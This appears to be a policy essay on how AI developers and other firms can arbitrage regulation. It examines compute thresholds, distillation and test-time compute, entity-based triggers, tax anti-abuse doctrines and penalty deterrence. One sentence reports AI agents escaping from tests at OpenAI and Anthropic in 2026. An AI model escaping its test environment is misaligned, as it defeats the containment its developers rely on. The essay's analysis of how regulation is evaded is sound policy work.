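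**Computation at the time of use** is the largest omission. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the same model generally does better with more time. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer can replace about 99% of the training computation. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request, but with 10^14 FLOP per request it might perform like a model trained with 10^26.

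The Act counts activities that enhance a model before deployment. Training a model to reason therefore counts, but the computation that it later spends on users' questions does not. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thought that covering reasoning models would mean stretching the Act's phrase about "cumulative" computation "quite far". (Caputo also expected gains from ordinary training to stall, which has not happened.)

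Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training computation and adding it to the total. They recognise that running every request at 1,000 times the usual cost would be expensive for a developer. A bigger problem is that customers often decide how long a model should work on a problem. A developer therefore cannot report that figure before release, and the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

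Another gap may become more important. The guidelines exclude research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a better training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask what should happen when a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold. The exclusion does not clearly cover lessons learnt by an AI system, but the discovery is not part of the new model's training in the ordinary sense either.

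### Whether developers have done this on purpose

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may have an incentive to keep models "just below the relevant regulatory thresholds", but they do not name a company that has done so. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter making much the same prediction, but they do not name one either. So the argument that companies deliberately avoid thresholds is based on their incentives, not on documents like those that exposed Apple's planning.

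These techniques alone are poor evidence that a developer intended to avoid a threshold. Small student models are cheap to run and reasoning improves answers, so developers would use both even without a threshold. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that could beat many larger models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. No American law using that threshold regulated the model's release at the time, so avoidance is an unlikely explanation.

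A cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP, with a gap just above it, would be more persuasive evidence that developers are avoiding the threshold. Researchers could look for this pattern, but many developers do not publish their training computation, and their own estimates can be off by 30%. An internal document comparing the cost of a slightly weaker model with the cost of compliance would settle whether one company had deliberately stayed under the threshold.

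The incentive to stay below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably differs between developers. A frontier developer gives up too much by training a model with a fraction of its rivals' compute. A smaller developer whose next model would use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP loses little by stopping at 9.6 × 10^24, and saves the whole cost of the extra duties.

### An old line catches too many models

A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models over time. When the Biden administration first used 10^26 FLOP, in a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado. About 20 models already appeared to be over the EU's lower threshold at the end of 2024.

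Developers of ordinary models then have to pay for risk assessments designed for exceptional ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned about the regulator, whose few technical experts would have to spread their attention over many more models.

In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so a model that would have been exceptional in 2023 may not be today. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage a risk, not as proof that the risk is absent.

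*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported on an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk.

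Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to pass the existing one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold matters more now that the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

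Raising the threshold would exempt more developers of ordinary models, but it would also make avoidance easier. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the student model in the table could use ten times as much counted computation and stay below it. Postponing the other criteria seems unwise for the same reason, because the Commission would use them to designate a capable model below the threshold.

### Testing capability directly

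The obvious replacement is to regulate models by what they can do. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This definition would treat a distilled model and a conventionally trained one alike if they had the same capabilities.

If finding a dangerous ability in a model brings new duties, its developer has a reason to run fewer tests and publish less. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. A developer could also test a reasoning model with little compute for each answer, get a mediocre score, and sell the model to customers who will let it use much more. An independent tester with a fixed, generous compute budget would limit both forms of avoidance.

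Timing is harder to fix, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but some dangerous abilities may appear during training, when nobody can measure them reliably.

Defining capability by comparison with the best models, as the EU does, creates another problem. A model that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon stops being one of the most advanced when better models come out, but it can still give the same help. A moving standard keeps the category small, which is useful for a regulator with a small staff, but it should not be the only test for dangers that don't depend on how a model compares with others.

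### Counting money

California's revenue test spares small companies, and a firm that wants to grow would not keep its revenue under $500 million for long. The law needs to combine the revenue of affiliated companies, because otherwise a group could put its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

But revenue has little to do with danger. A well-funded laboratory could train one of the world's most capable models before it has a product to sell, and so escape the strictest rules without trying to.

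A test based on training cost is closer to the activity. It also offsets one defect of a fixed FLOP threshold, which would cover more ordinary models as computation gets cheaper each year. Under a cost test, those models would drop out. But companies can influence prices. For example, a developer that rents chips from its own investor might get a steep discount. Senate Bill 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, addressed this by valuing computation at average market prices. Cost tests also miss cheap distillation, much as compute thresholds do.

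### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Its duties would apply to the developer's activities as a whole, and could cover how it guards valuable algorithms against theft, whether it vets employees who could sabotage its systems, and how it uses models internally.

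This removes several of the arguments described above. Nobody has to decide whether a fine-tuned model is a new model, because the company is covered either way. Nor can a covered company escape the rules by releasing a student model and keeping the teacher model private, or by running hundreds of small models together instead of one large one. The approach is familiar from banking, where a product can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the firm.

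Companies could try to avoid the trigger by dividing their research spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, as the common control tests in banking regulation do. They also expect such attempts to be obvious, since only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Their reply is fairly convincing for subsidiaries but less so for accounting categories. A company spending close to $1 billion on research could book part of it as product engineering, or have a cloud provider bear some of the cost in return for a share of later sales. Being well known to regulators did not stop the large sponsors of bank conduits from moving assets off their balance sheets.

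The more serious weakness is coverage, because a small firm that distils or fine-tunes someone else's powerful model might spend only a few million dollars, far below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many such firms, and say they have no very good answer.

They also discuss a combination in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under the rules. A spending test could be added. This seems to handle the distillation scheme in the table better than either test alone, because training the unreleased teacher would be enough to trigger the duties. The regulator would still have to learn that the teacher exists, and the rule would not cover a student whose teacher belongs to another company.

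## Do purpose-based standards close the gap?

Firms can find some way around every trigger for AI duties discussed so far, whether it is based on computation, revenue or research spending. Lawmakers could instead state their goal and let someone decide later whether a firm has met it. An open-ended duty, such as keeping risks acceptably low, would replace the numerical rule. An anti-avoidance clause would keep the rule but let an authority disregard arrangements firms make to escape it. Tax authorities have the longest experience with this approach, about ninety years.

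### Who pays to give a law its content

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of when somebody works out what the law requires. Officials settle a speed limit in advance, but each driver has to work out on the road what a duty to drive safely requires, and a judge works it out again after an accident. Rules therefore cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and to apply. (Simplicity is a separate matter. A rule can fit on a road sign, and a standard can run to a page of factors.)

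How often people do the thing in question then decides which is cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $2 million to research and write and $100 each time somebody applies it. A standard costs $100,000 to enact, but $5,000 in advice and court time for each case. For N cases,

cost of the rule = 2,000,000 + 100 × N, and cost of the standard = 100,000 + 5,000 × N.

The rule is cheaper when there are 388 or more cases. It makes sense to write rules for things that millions of people do every day and to leave rare and varied conduct to a standard.

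Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A standard guides only those who can predict what a judge will decide, or who pay someone to predict it.

Arbitrage complicates this because N depends on what the rule leaves out. A drafter may sensibly ignore a rare transaction, but the omission gives firms a reason to carry it out more often. The first Basel accord's zero weight for short credit lines may have looked like a minor detail in 1988, before banks designed their conduits to take advantage of it.

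The tax scholar David Weisbach argues in *Formalism in the Tax Law* that drafters who rely on rules alone have to cover every strange transaction someone might invent, so the rules become very long and still miss some. He proposes fairly simple rules for ordinary business, plus a standard against abuse. The standard can deter a scheme that nobody foresaw, because its designers have to allow for the chance that a court will disregard the scheme. If a scheme costs $3 million to set up and saves $10 million in tax, but would fail in court three times out of four, its expected saving is $2.5 million, which is less than the setup cost even without a penalty.

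Levmore's *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* highlights Weisbach's point that the government can use an anti-abuse rule to collect more tax than the letter of the law requires, but a business that the letter treats too harshly cannot use the rule to pay less.

### One tax shelter under three tests

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which in turn owned 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had simply given her the shares, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. The tax code treated shareholders more gently when a company reorganised, so she arranged a reorganisation:

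1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September Averill dissolved and handed her its only assets, the Monitor shares.
4. She sold them at once for $133,333.33, subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

The amount she reported was 43% smaller than the dividend would have been, and the top tax rate on capital gains was lower. Averill had existed for six days and done no other business.

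The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory because she had met every element of the statutory definition of a reorganisation. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). The justices read the statute to cover only transfers made under a plan to reorganise a business, and Gregory had no such plan. They called her scheme "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization". They did not rely on her motive, and they accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits.

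American courts built on that case to develop the *economic substance doctrine*, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, set out the statutory test. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from its federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it.

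Gregory's reorganisation fails both parts of the test, and failing either would have been enough. A dividend would have left her owning the same shares by the end of the same week, so Averill added only a tax saving, and she had no other purpose for it. The tax authority could tax her as if Averill had never existed, and she would owe a penalty even if she had acted in good faith.

The United Kingdom enacted a general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) in 2013. Its first test is whether a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangements, according to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*. For Gregory it was the only purpose. The next test, which lawyers call the *double reasonableness* test, is whether the arrangements "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the tax provisions concerned, according to HM Revenue and Customs' *Information about the General Anti-Abuse Rule*.

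The repetition of "reasonable" protects taxpayers. Suppose ten competent tax advisers examine a scheme and three consider it a reasonable use of the law. A court deciding for itself what was reasonable could side with the other seven. Under the British test, the scheme survives if the three advisers' view is a reasonable one to hold. *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test* (Hatjantonas, 2012) traces the idea to a report by the barrister Graham Aaronson, who wanted to protect any reasonable exercise of the choices that tax law offers.

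Gregory would probably still lose. Under the statute, courts must consider whether the arrangements involve contrived or abnormal steps and whether their results fit the policy behind the law. A company that exists for six days to pass on one block of shares is hard to defend on either ground. The Board of Tax Appeals' acceptance of the scheme would not help her much, because the Board decided only that she had complied with the wording of the law, and the GAAR is meant for schemes that comply in that way.

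HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) must refer the arrangements, or equivalent ones, to an advisory panel before it can apply the GAAR. Three panel members hear each case and normally give an opinion within 60 days of receiving the material. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* notes that a court must consider the panel's opinion but need not follow it.

### A harder case

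Gregory's company did no business, which made the case fairly easy. Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, used a real mismatch between two parts of the 2017 American tax reform, a deduction for dividends from foreign subsidiaries and a new tax on those subsidiaries' income. A company that sold a subsidiary before the last day of the tax year could claim the deduction without paying the new tax on the gain.

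Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Tenth Circuit Codifies the Reach of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) describes how the group did this over four days in December 2018, in a plan called Project Soy. Three steps gave a Belgian subsidiary $4.8 billion of profits for tax purposes. An affiliate then sold the subsidiary to the group's British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. The law treated such a gain as a dividend up to the subsidiary's profits, so Liberty Global claimed a deduction for the whole gain and sued for a refund of about $110 million.

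The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation, but the trial court struck it down because the Treasury had not consulted the public first. In April 2026 a divided panel of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied the deduction under the economic substance doctrine. Liberty Global had conceded that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax, but it argued that the doctrine was not relevant to a company that had followed the code, and that some of the steps were basic business transactions, such as setting up a company. The court treated all the steps taken over the four days as a single transaction, because otherwise any scheme could gain protection by including an ordinary step.

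Judge Allison Eid dissented. As Fenwick's *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine* explains, she argued that the underlying gain was real, that a taxpayer may choose when to realise a gain, and that courts should not rescue Congress from its drafting errors. In August the full court declined to rehear the case, though three of its twelve judges favoured rehearing it. In the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), Eid wrote that the majority's test relied too heavily on courts and the government to tell taxpayers what the law requires.

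Eid has a good argument about who should repair a statute. But Congress could fairly have changed the law only for later years, so Liberty Global would have kept the benefit of the 2018 sale. An amended injunction against Apple would likewise have applied only to later conduct.

### How often authorities use these powers, and whether they work

American tax officials used the 2010 test sparingly until 2022, when they began raising it in a wider range of audits. In November 2025, the U.S. Tax Court unanimously upheld a 40% penalty on payments to supposed insurance companies in *Patel v. Commissioner*, and Liberty Global lost five months later. In a pending case, *Harty v. Commissioner*, the government wants to apply the doctrine to people who sold assets in instalments to delay tax but received the proceeds immediately. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on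 Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) expects officials to become more aggressive.

The British rule's panel gave its first opinion in July 2017, four years after the law took effect, on a scheme for paying employees in gold bullion. Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) counted four opinions by that December, and Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour* reported that all of them supported the tax authority. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* says that a later opinion, about repaying a shareholder's loan through group companies, deals with when arrangements may not be abusive.

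Four opinions in four years could mean that the rule deterred people from abusive schemes, or that officials hardly used it. There are some signs that it did not stop the schemes. AAT Comment reported that, since the GAAR began, HMRC had added 18 schemes to its public list of those it intended to challenge, but thought it too early to tell whether the rule would deter people effectively. In July 2026 the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) was still giving opinions on disguised pay, the same broad problem as in the gold bullion scheme. This evidence is weak, because cases reach the panel years after people enter the schemes, and nobody can count the schemes that advisers abandoned.

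A before-and-after comparison would not settle the question either. In 2014 Parliament also gave officials the power to demand disputed tax before a case ended, which removed much of the benefit of delay. A fall in avoidance after that date could be due to either law. The GAAR also had no penalty of its own for its first three years, so someone who lost under it mostly paid the tax they would have owed anyway.

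The evidence therefore shows that these powers can defeat particular schemes after the fact, but not how much they reduce avoidance overall.

### Anti-avoidance clauses outside tax

Other laws have similar clauses, which differ mainly in what the authority has to prove:

| Provision | What the authority must show | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | The platform's conduct undermines effective compliance with its duties | The Commission can specify what the platform must do |
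| US Dodd-Frank Act, derivatives | Someone wilfully structured a deal to evade the rules on swaps | The deal counts as a swap |
| US Dodd-Frank Act, limits on banks' own trading | An activity "functions as an evasion" of the limits | The regulator orders the bank to stop |
| UK Consumer Duty | The firm fell short of what a prudent firm would do to deliver good outcomes for customers | The usual penalties and redress |

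Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Two of its clauses show how a few words can change what a regulator must prove. To treat a deal as a disguised swap, the derivatives regulator has to prove intent, and a legitimate business purpose counts in the trader's favour. Under the clause on banks' own trading, the test is effect, so a regulator can act without evidence of intent like the Lehman emails.

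Article 13 also applies regardless of motive, and it expressly covers interface design and choices presented in a non-neutral way. Apple's "scary" warning screen would be an obvious candidate. But the Commission based its 2025 fines against Apple and Meta on their specific duties, so we can learn little from those cases about what Article 13 adds. The article also prohibits firms from splitting up a service to stay below the size thresholds. A law based on research spending would need the same kind of clause.

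The Consumer Duty goes further than the other provisions because it does not depend on an underlying rule that a firm might avoid. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, has applied the duty since July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including by acting in good faith, avoiding causing foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. That summer, the FCA told banks with the lowest savings rates to explain how those rates gave customers fair value. No rule set a minimum rate that the banks could narrowly meet.

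Under *outcome-based regulation*, a bad result for a customer does not by itself put the firm in breach. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that outcome duties in British financial regulation and in data protection look absolute but are applied less strictly. Once a regulator publishes guidance, a firm that followed it may only have to fix the problem for the future. Regulators mainly ask for a good system of internal controls, and since no such system prevents every failure, they find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. The resulting duty is something like due diligence, stricter than ordinary reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

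### Notice, discretion and caution

The usual complaint about standards is that people cannot know in advance what the law forbids. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* (2026) says that the Liberty Global decision gives no meaningful guidance on when the economic substance doctrine applies. The statute is little help because it requires courts to decide relevance as if Congress had never enacted it. According to the majority, the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer seeks a benefit that Congress did not intend. In *Patel*, the Tax Court treated relevance as separate from the two-part test and looked at how earlier courts had applied the doctrine to the provision at issue. Eid's dissent, quoted in NTUF's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit*, called the majority's approach a "blank check" for the government.

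But uncertainty does not affect all taxpayers equally. A company whose plan has no purpose besides tax knows it is taking a risk, even if it cannot say how a court will rule. Rulings are also more predictable than the wording of the tests suggests. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study of how courts decide corporate tax-abuse cases, finds patterns regular enough for lawyers on both sides to exploit. These patterns help companies know in advance what courts will reject, but they also weaken the deterrent somewhat, because companies can use them to design better schemes.

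The complaint about discretion has more evidence behind it. Choi (2019), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, argues that the traditional tests ignore the statute at issue, and that results are inconsistent because only some judges consider it anyway. Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, describes judges who reject or limit the doctrines because they think taxpayers should be able to rely on the statute's words. Two companies with the same scheme could therefore get different rulings depending on the judge. Officials vary too. Crowell & Moring's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* complains that American examiners began raising the doctrine more often without clear guidance on when it was relevant.

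Choi would have judges treat the anti-abuse doctrines as presumptions about what a statute means, which the statute's text could rebut. This would at least make every judge look at the same thing. Britain relies on its panel, which publishes reasoned opinions and stands between officials and the taxpayer. The panel is less independent than a court, since HMRC's commissioners appoint its chair and members, according to *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*.

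A vague law can also deter honest firms from legitimate plans. Suppose a company expects to gain $2 million from a reorganisation with real business reasons, but its advisers see a 5% chance of losing a legal challenge that would cost it $50 million. The expected loss is $2.5 million, more than the gain, so the company abandons a plan that the courts would probably have upheld. The law firm Macfarlanes predicted a similar problem in *The GAAR* (2012). It noted that Aaronson's study group had aimed at highly artificial schemes, whereas the actual law uses a test of reasonableness, and it expected considerable uncertainty about normal tax planning.

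The double reasonableness test reduces this problem by resolving doubtful cases in the taxpayer's favour. Tax Journal's *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (2013) adds that the official guidance allows people to take the tax consequences of a transaction into account. But the test also lets moderately aggressive schemes survive. A legislature must choose between these two errors, and its choice should depend on the harm at stake. A government can replace tax revenue lost to a borderline scheme, but it cannot undo a disaster caused by a dangerous AI model, which is a reason to give AI developers less benefit of the doubt.

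### How firms game a standard

Standards give firms no number to aim for, but firms can often recreate one. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan described this process in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), about British attempts to control creative accounting through broad principles. Companies and their advisers oppose the broad wording, ask officials to clarify it, and then treat each clarification as a new rule to work around.

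Kaplow's analysis helps explain why officials go along with this. If a thousand firms have the same question, one published answer is much cheaper than a thousand legal opinions. HMRC's guidance on the GAAR includes examples that run past page 100, which honest taxpayers need but people who design tax schemes can also read.

If a regulator promises in its guidance that anyone who takes five steps is safe, firms will take those steps at the lowest possible cost. HMRC instead gives examples of when arrangements might or might not be abusive, and keeps the right to object to a scheme that resembles a safe example in everything except its purpose.

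Firms can also manufacture evidence of a good purpose. Officials cannot observe purpose directly, so they rely on documents as a proxy. After the Liberty Global ruling, Preng and colleagues advised companies to write down their genuine business reasons at the time of a transaction. This is sensible advice for an honest company, but a dishonest one can write the same memo, much as Ford fitted a seat that nobody would use. Doing so is riskier, though, because a false memo has to agree with years of emails, and once employees lie about their reasons, the conduct looks more like evasion than avoidance.

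A firm can also choose not to know about problems. Duties of care often depend on what the firm knew or could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring produces evidence against the firm and obliges it to intervene, whereas minimal monitoring lets it plead ignorance. A good standard therefore has to require firms to look for problems.

Finally, courts still have to interpret the wording of an anti-avoidance clause. Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management* reports a British case about a company that bought a debt claim and paid no British tax on the interest because a treaty with Ireland exempted it. The treaty withholds the exemption if a main purpose of the deal was to "take advantage of" it. HMRC argued that this must have been the purpose, since the deal would have lost money without the exemption. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that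 the phrase requires more than benefiting from the treaty.

After the Enron scandal, McBarnet concluded that such disasters will continue as long as companies are not committed to the intent of the law and business culture admires clever ways around it. That may be right, but a legislature has few ways to change a culture directly. It can make these workarounds less profitable and less certain to succeed, and standards do this to some extent.

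### Open-ended duties in AI law

AI law already contains many open-ended duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide "adequate" cybersecurity. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable". Organisations that use such systems must give their human overseers appropriate training, which depends on what the system does.

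The Act lets firms meet these duties by following specific rules. Once EU technical standards exist, the law will presume that a high-risk system built to them complies. Reed and colleagues warn that the Act's detailed list of processes tends to make compliance a tick-box exercise.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more flexible. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a company that follows only the wording is departing from what it signed. Developers that refuse to sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

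The code's weak point is that developers set their own limits. A signatory defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and explains why the risk at each tier is acceptable. This is reasonable, since the companies know the most about their models and no official could write good limits for all of them. But the banks behind the conduits also wrote their own definition of default, and it made the limit on their guarantees almost meaningless. The Commission would need to examine how a developer chose its tiers as well as whether it stayed within them.

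American states have mostly preferred disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It does not impose a general duty to keep models safe, so a developer could publish an undemanding framework and comply with it fully. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but amendments brought the law closer to California's. Colorado's AI law, as first enacted in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination, but presumed that a company had done so if it met the law's listed requirements.

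### What a purpose clause for frontier developers could say

Kaplow's frequency test favours standards for frontier AI. The United States has only a handful of frontier developers, their methods differ, and a detailed rule could be obsolete before it has been applied many times. New York's law on hiring tools covers far more firms, which all do roughly the same thing, so clearer rules would suit it better. But courts develop the meaning of a standard by deciding cases, and a handful of frontier developers will produce few of them. A regulator would have to supply some of that meaning through published opinions.

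A clause that borrows from the British GAAR might read:

> The regulator may apply a duty under this law to a developer that has made an arrangement to avoid it, if avoiding the duty was a main purpose of the arrangement, the arrangement leaves the risk that the duty addresses substantially unchanged, and nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable way to develop, test or supply the model.

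This would work well against the human "veneer" on hiring software, because an employee who passes on the software's list unchanged does nothing to reduce the risk to applicants. The company would struggle to name another purpose for the step.

A purpose-based clause would do much less about distillation. A company that sells only a small student model can truthfully say that small models are cheaper to run, and avoiding the compute threshold might not be one of its main purposes. But if the company's documents showed that it had published the teacher model's synthetic text to keep the student under the EU threshold, the clause would apply, because publishing the text did not make the student any safer.

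The anti-avoidance clause would not apply to the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, since there is no sign that either company planned to avoid the AI Act. Such a clause covers only deliberate avoidance. To cover situations it did not foresee, a legislature needs to impose a broader duty on developers. It could require them to take reasonable care, from training until a model's withdrawal, to prevent the model from seriously harming people outside the company. The exact legal status of a test would then matter less.

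Such a duty would have to account for developers' inability to fully predict what their models will do. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation normally assumes the people responsible can foresee and control risks, and that autonomous AI undermines both assumptions. Regulators have still refused to accept autonomy as an excuse. When the Dutch tax authority's automated system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because whoever chooses to deploy a system and use its output is responsible for it. The same reasoning supports giving developers a duty of care over what they build, test and connect to the internet, but not requiring them to guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

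A regulator could limit the burden on honest developers by answering their questions in advance, as American customs does for importers. It could also refer disputes to a panel of outside experts who must decide within 60 days. Someone other than the regulator or the developers would need to choose the panel's members, and independent members may be hard to find because many experts in the field have worked for one of the companies.

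Courts in the EU might be able to do some of this without a new clause, because EU law has a general principle against abuse. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had exported starch products to Switzerland, collected an export subsidy and immediately brought the goods back. The EU's highest court held that a company can lose a benefit if it meets the formal conditions without achieving the rules' purpose, and has created those conditions artificially to get the benefit. Nobody has yet tested this principle against the AI Act. The court also stressed that repaying a subsidy is not a penalty, and so does not need a clear and unambiguous legal basis. By the same reasoning, the Commission might be able to disregard a developer's arrangement and treat the developer as covered by the Act, but would have more difficulty fining it for the period before that decision.

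## How large must a penalty be to make arbitrage unprofitable?

A penalty discourages arbitrage only if it takes away more than the firm expects to gain. If a firm's arrangement fails in court and the firm merely has to start doing what lawmakers intended, it loses some legal fees but keeps whatever it gained in the meantime. British taxpayers were roughly in this position until the general anti-abuse rule got a penalty of its own.

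### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, supplied the usual way to calculate this. The essay, first published in 1968, treats offending like any other economic choice. People offend if they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and money on something else. Say that an offence brings in an income Y, that the chance of conviction is p, and that the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum f. The offender's expected utility is then

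p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value the offender puts on each income. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this simplifies to Y − p × f.

With arbitrage it helps to split p in two. Let d be the chance that an authority detects the conduct, and q the chance that a court then holds it unlawful. Call the gain G and the penalty F. If nobody notices the scheme, the firm keeps G. If an authority notices but the court accepts the scheme, the firm also keeps G. Only if the firm is both noticed and defeated, which has a probability of d × q, does it pay F. Its expected profit is therefore G − d × q × F, and the scheme is unprofitable when

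d × q × F > G.

(G is what remains after the cost of setting up the scheme. F covers everything the firm loses by losing, so legal costs and departing customers belong in it too.)

A hypothetical firm stands to gain €200 million, with d = 0.3 and q = 0.4. Its chance of paying a fine is 0.12, so F must exceed €200 million ÷ 0.12, or about €1.67 billion. If the law caps the fine at 3% of turnover and the firm has a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. Even if the regulator imposes that maximum whenever it fines the firm, the expected penalty is only €144 million, which leaves the firm with an expected net gain of €56 million.

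Now suppose a purpose-based standard raises q to 0.8. A penalty of about €833 million is then enough, and the cap allows it. Better detection could also make the scheme unprofitable. With the fine at its cap and q still at 0.4, this happens once d exceeds about 0.42.

A delayed penalty must be larger to have the same effect, because the firm can earn a return on the money in the meantime. If the firm earns 10% a year and the penalty arrives five years after the gain, the €1.67 billion penalty must rise to about €2.7 billion.

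### Why q is the special difficulty

For ordinary evasion, such as knowingly declaring a false price to customs, q is close to one, so the offender's best protection is to keep d low. In arbitrage, d is often high and the firm relies on a low q instead. Apple published its terms for outside links on the day they took effect, so d was about as high as it can be, and the dispute was entirely over whether the terms were lawful.

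A firm can also spend money to lower q. Suppose the firm in the example spends €10 million on legal advice and redesign, which cuts q from 0.4 to 0.3. At the capped fine, the expected penalty falls from €144 million to €108 million, a saving of more than three times what the firm spent. The advice may also reduce F. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only for intentional or negligent breaches, and a firm with a respectable legal opinion will argue that its breach was neither.

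If F is raised to make up for a low q, firms with better legal arguments face larger penalties when those arguments fail. In the example, the required penalty is 8.3 times the gain, which is the product of two factors. The first, 3.3, makes up for schemes that go undetected, which seems fair because a firm shouldn't benefit from being hard to find among many others. The second, 2.5, makes up for the chance that the firm was right about the law, so it grows with the strength of the firm's argument. Courts, by contrast, tend to treat a reasonable mistake about an unclear law more leniently. This is the main reason to raise q instead of F when q is low.

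The first court ruling on a design abruptly changes q, the probability that a court will find the design unlawful, for every firm using it. Before the ruling, q might be 0.4; afterwards it is near one or near zero. A regulator that brings a test case early can therefore deter many firms with a single modest fine, but if it loses, it will have publicized the loophole.

### Why not just set an enormous fine?

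In theory, a government can always offset a low chance of conviction (p) with a harsher punishment (f). Becker shows that if offenders respond only to p × f, halving p and doubling f leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on police and courts. At the limit, the government would catch almost nobody and ruin the few it caught. Becker saw something like this in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English-speaking countries, which punished convicts severely but convicted few offenders.

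Becker also gave reasons why the trade is worse than it looks. People with experience of the courts generally thought that offenders respond more to a change in the chance of punishment than to a change in its severity. Early estimates from American state data on seven serious crimes mostly supported this view. The estimates are only loosely relevant here, because they cover crimes such as burglary and a company's legal department may weigh risks differently.

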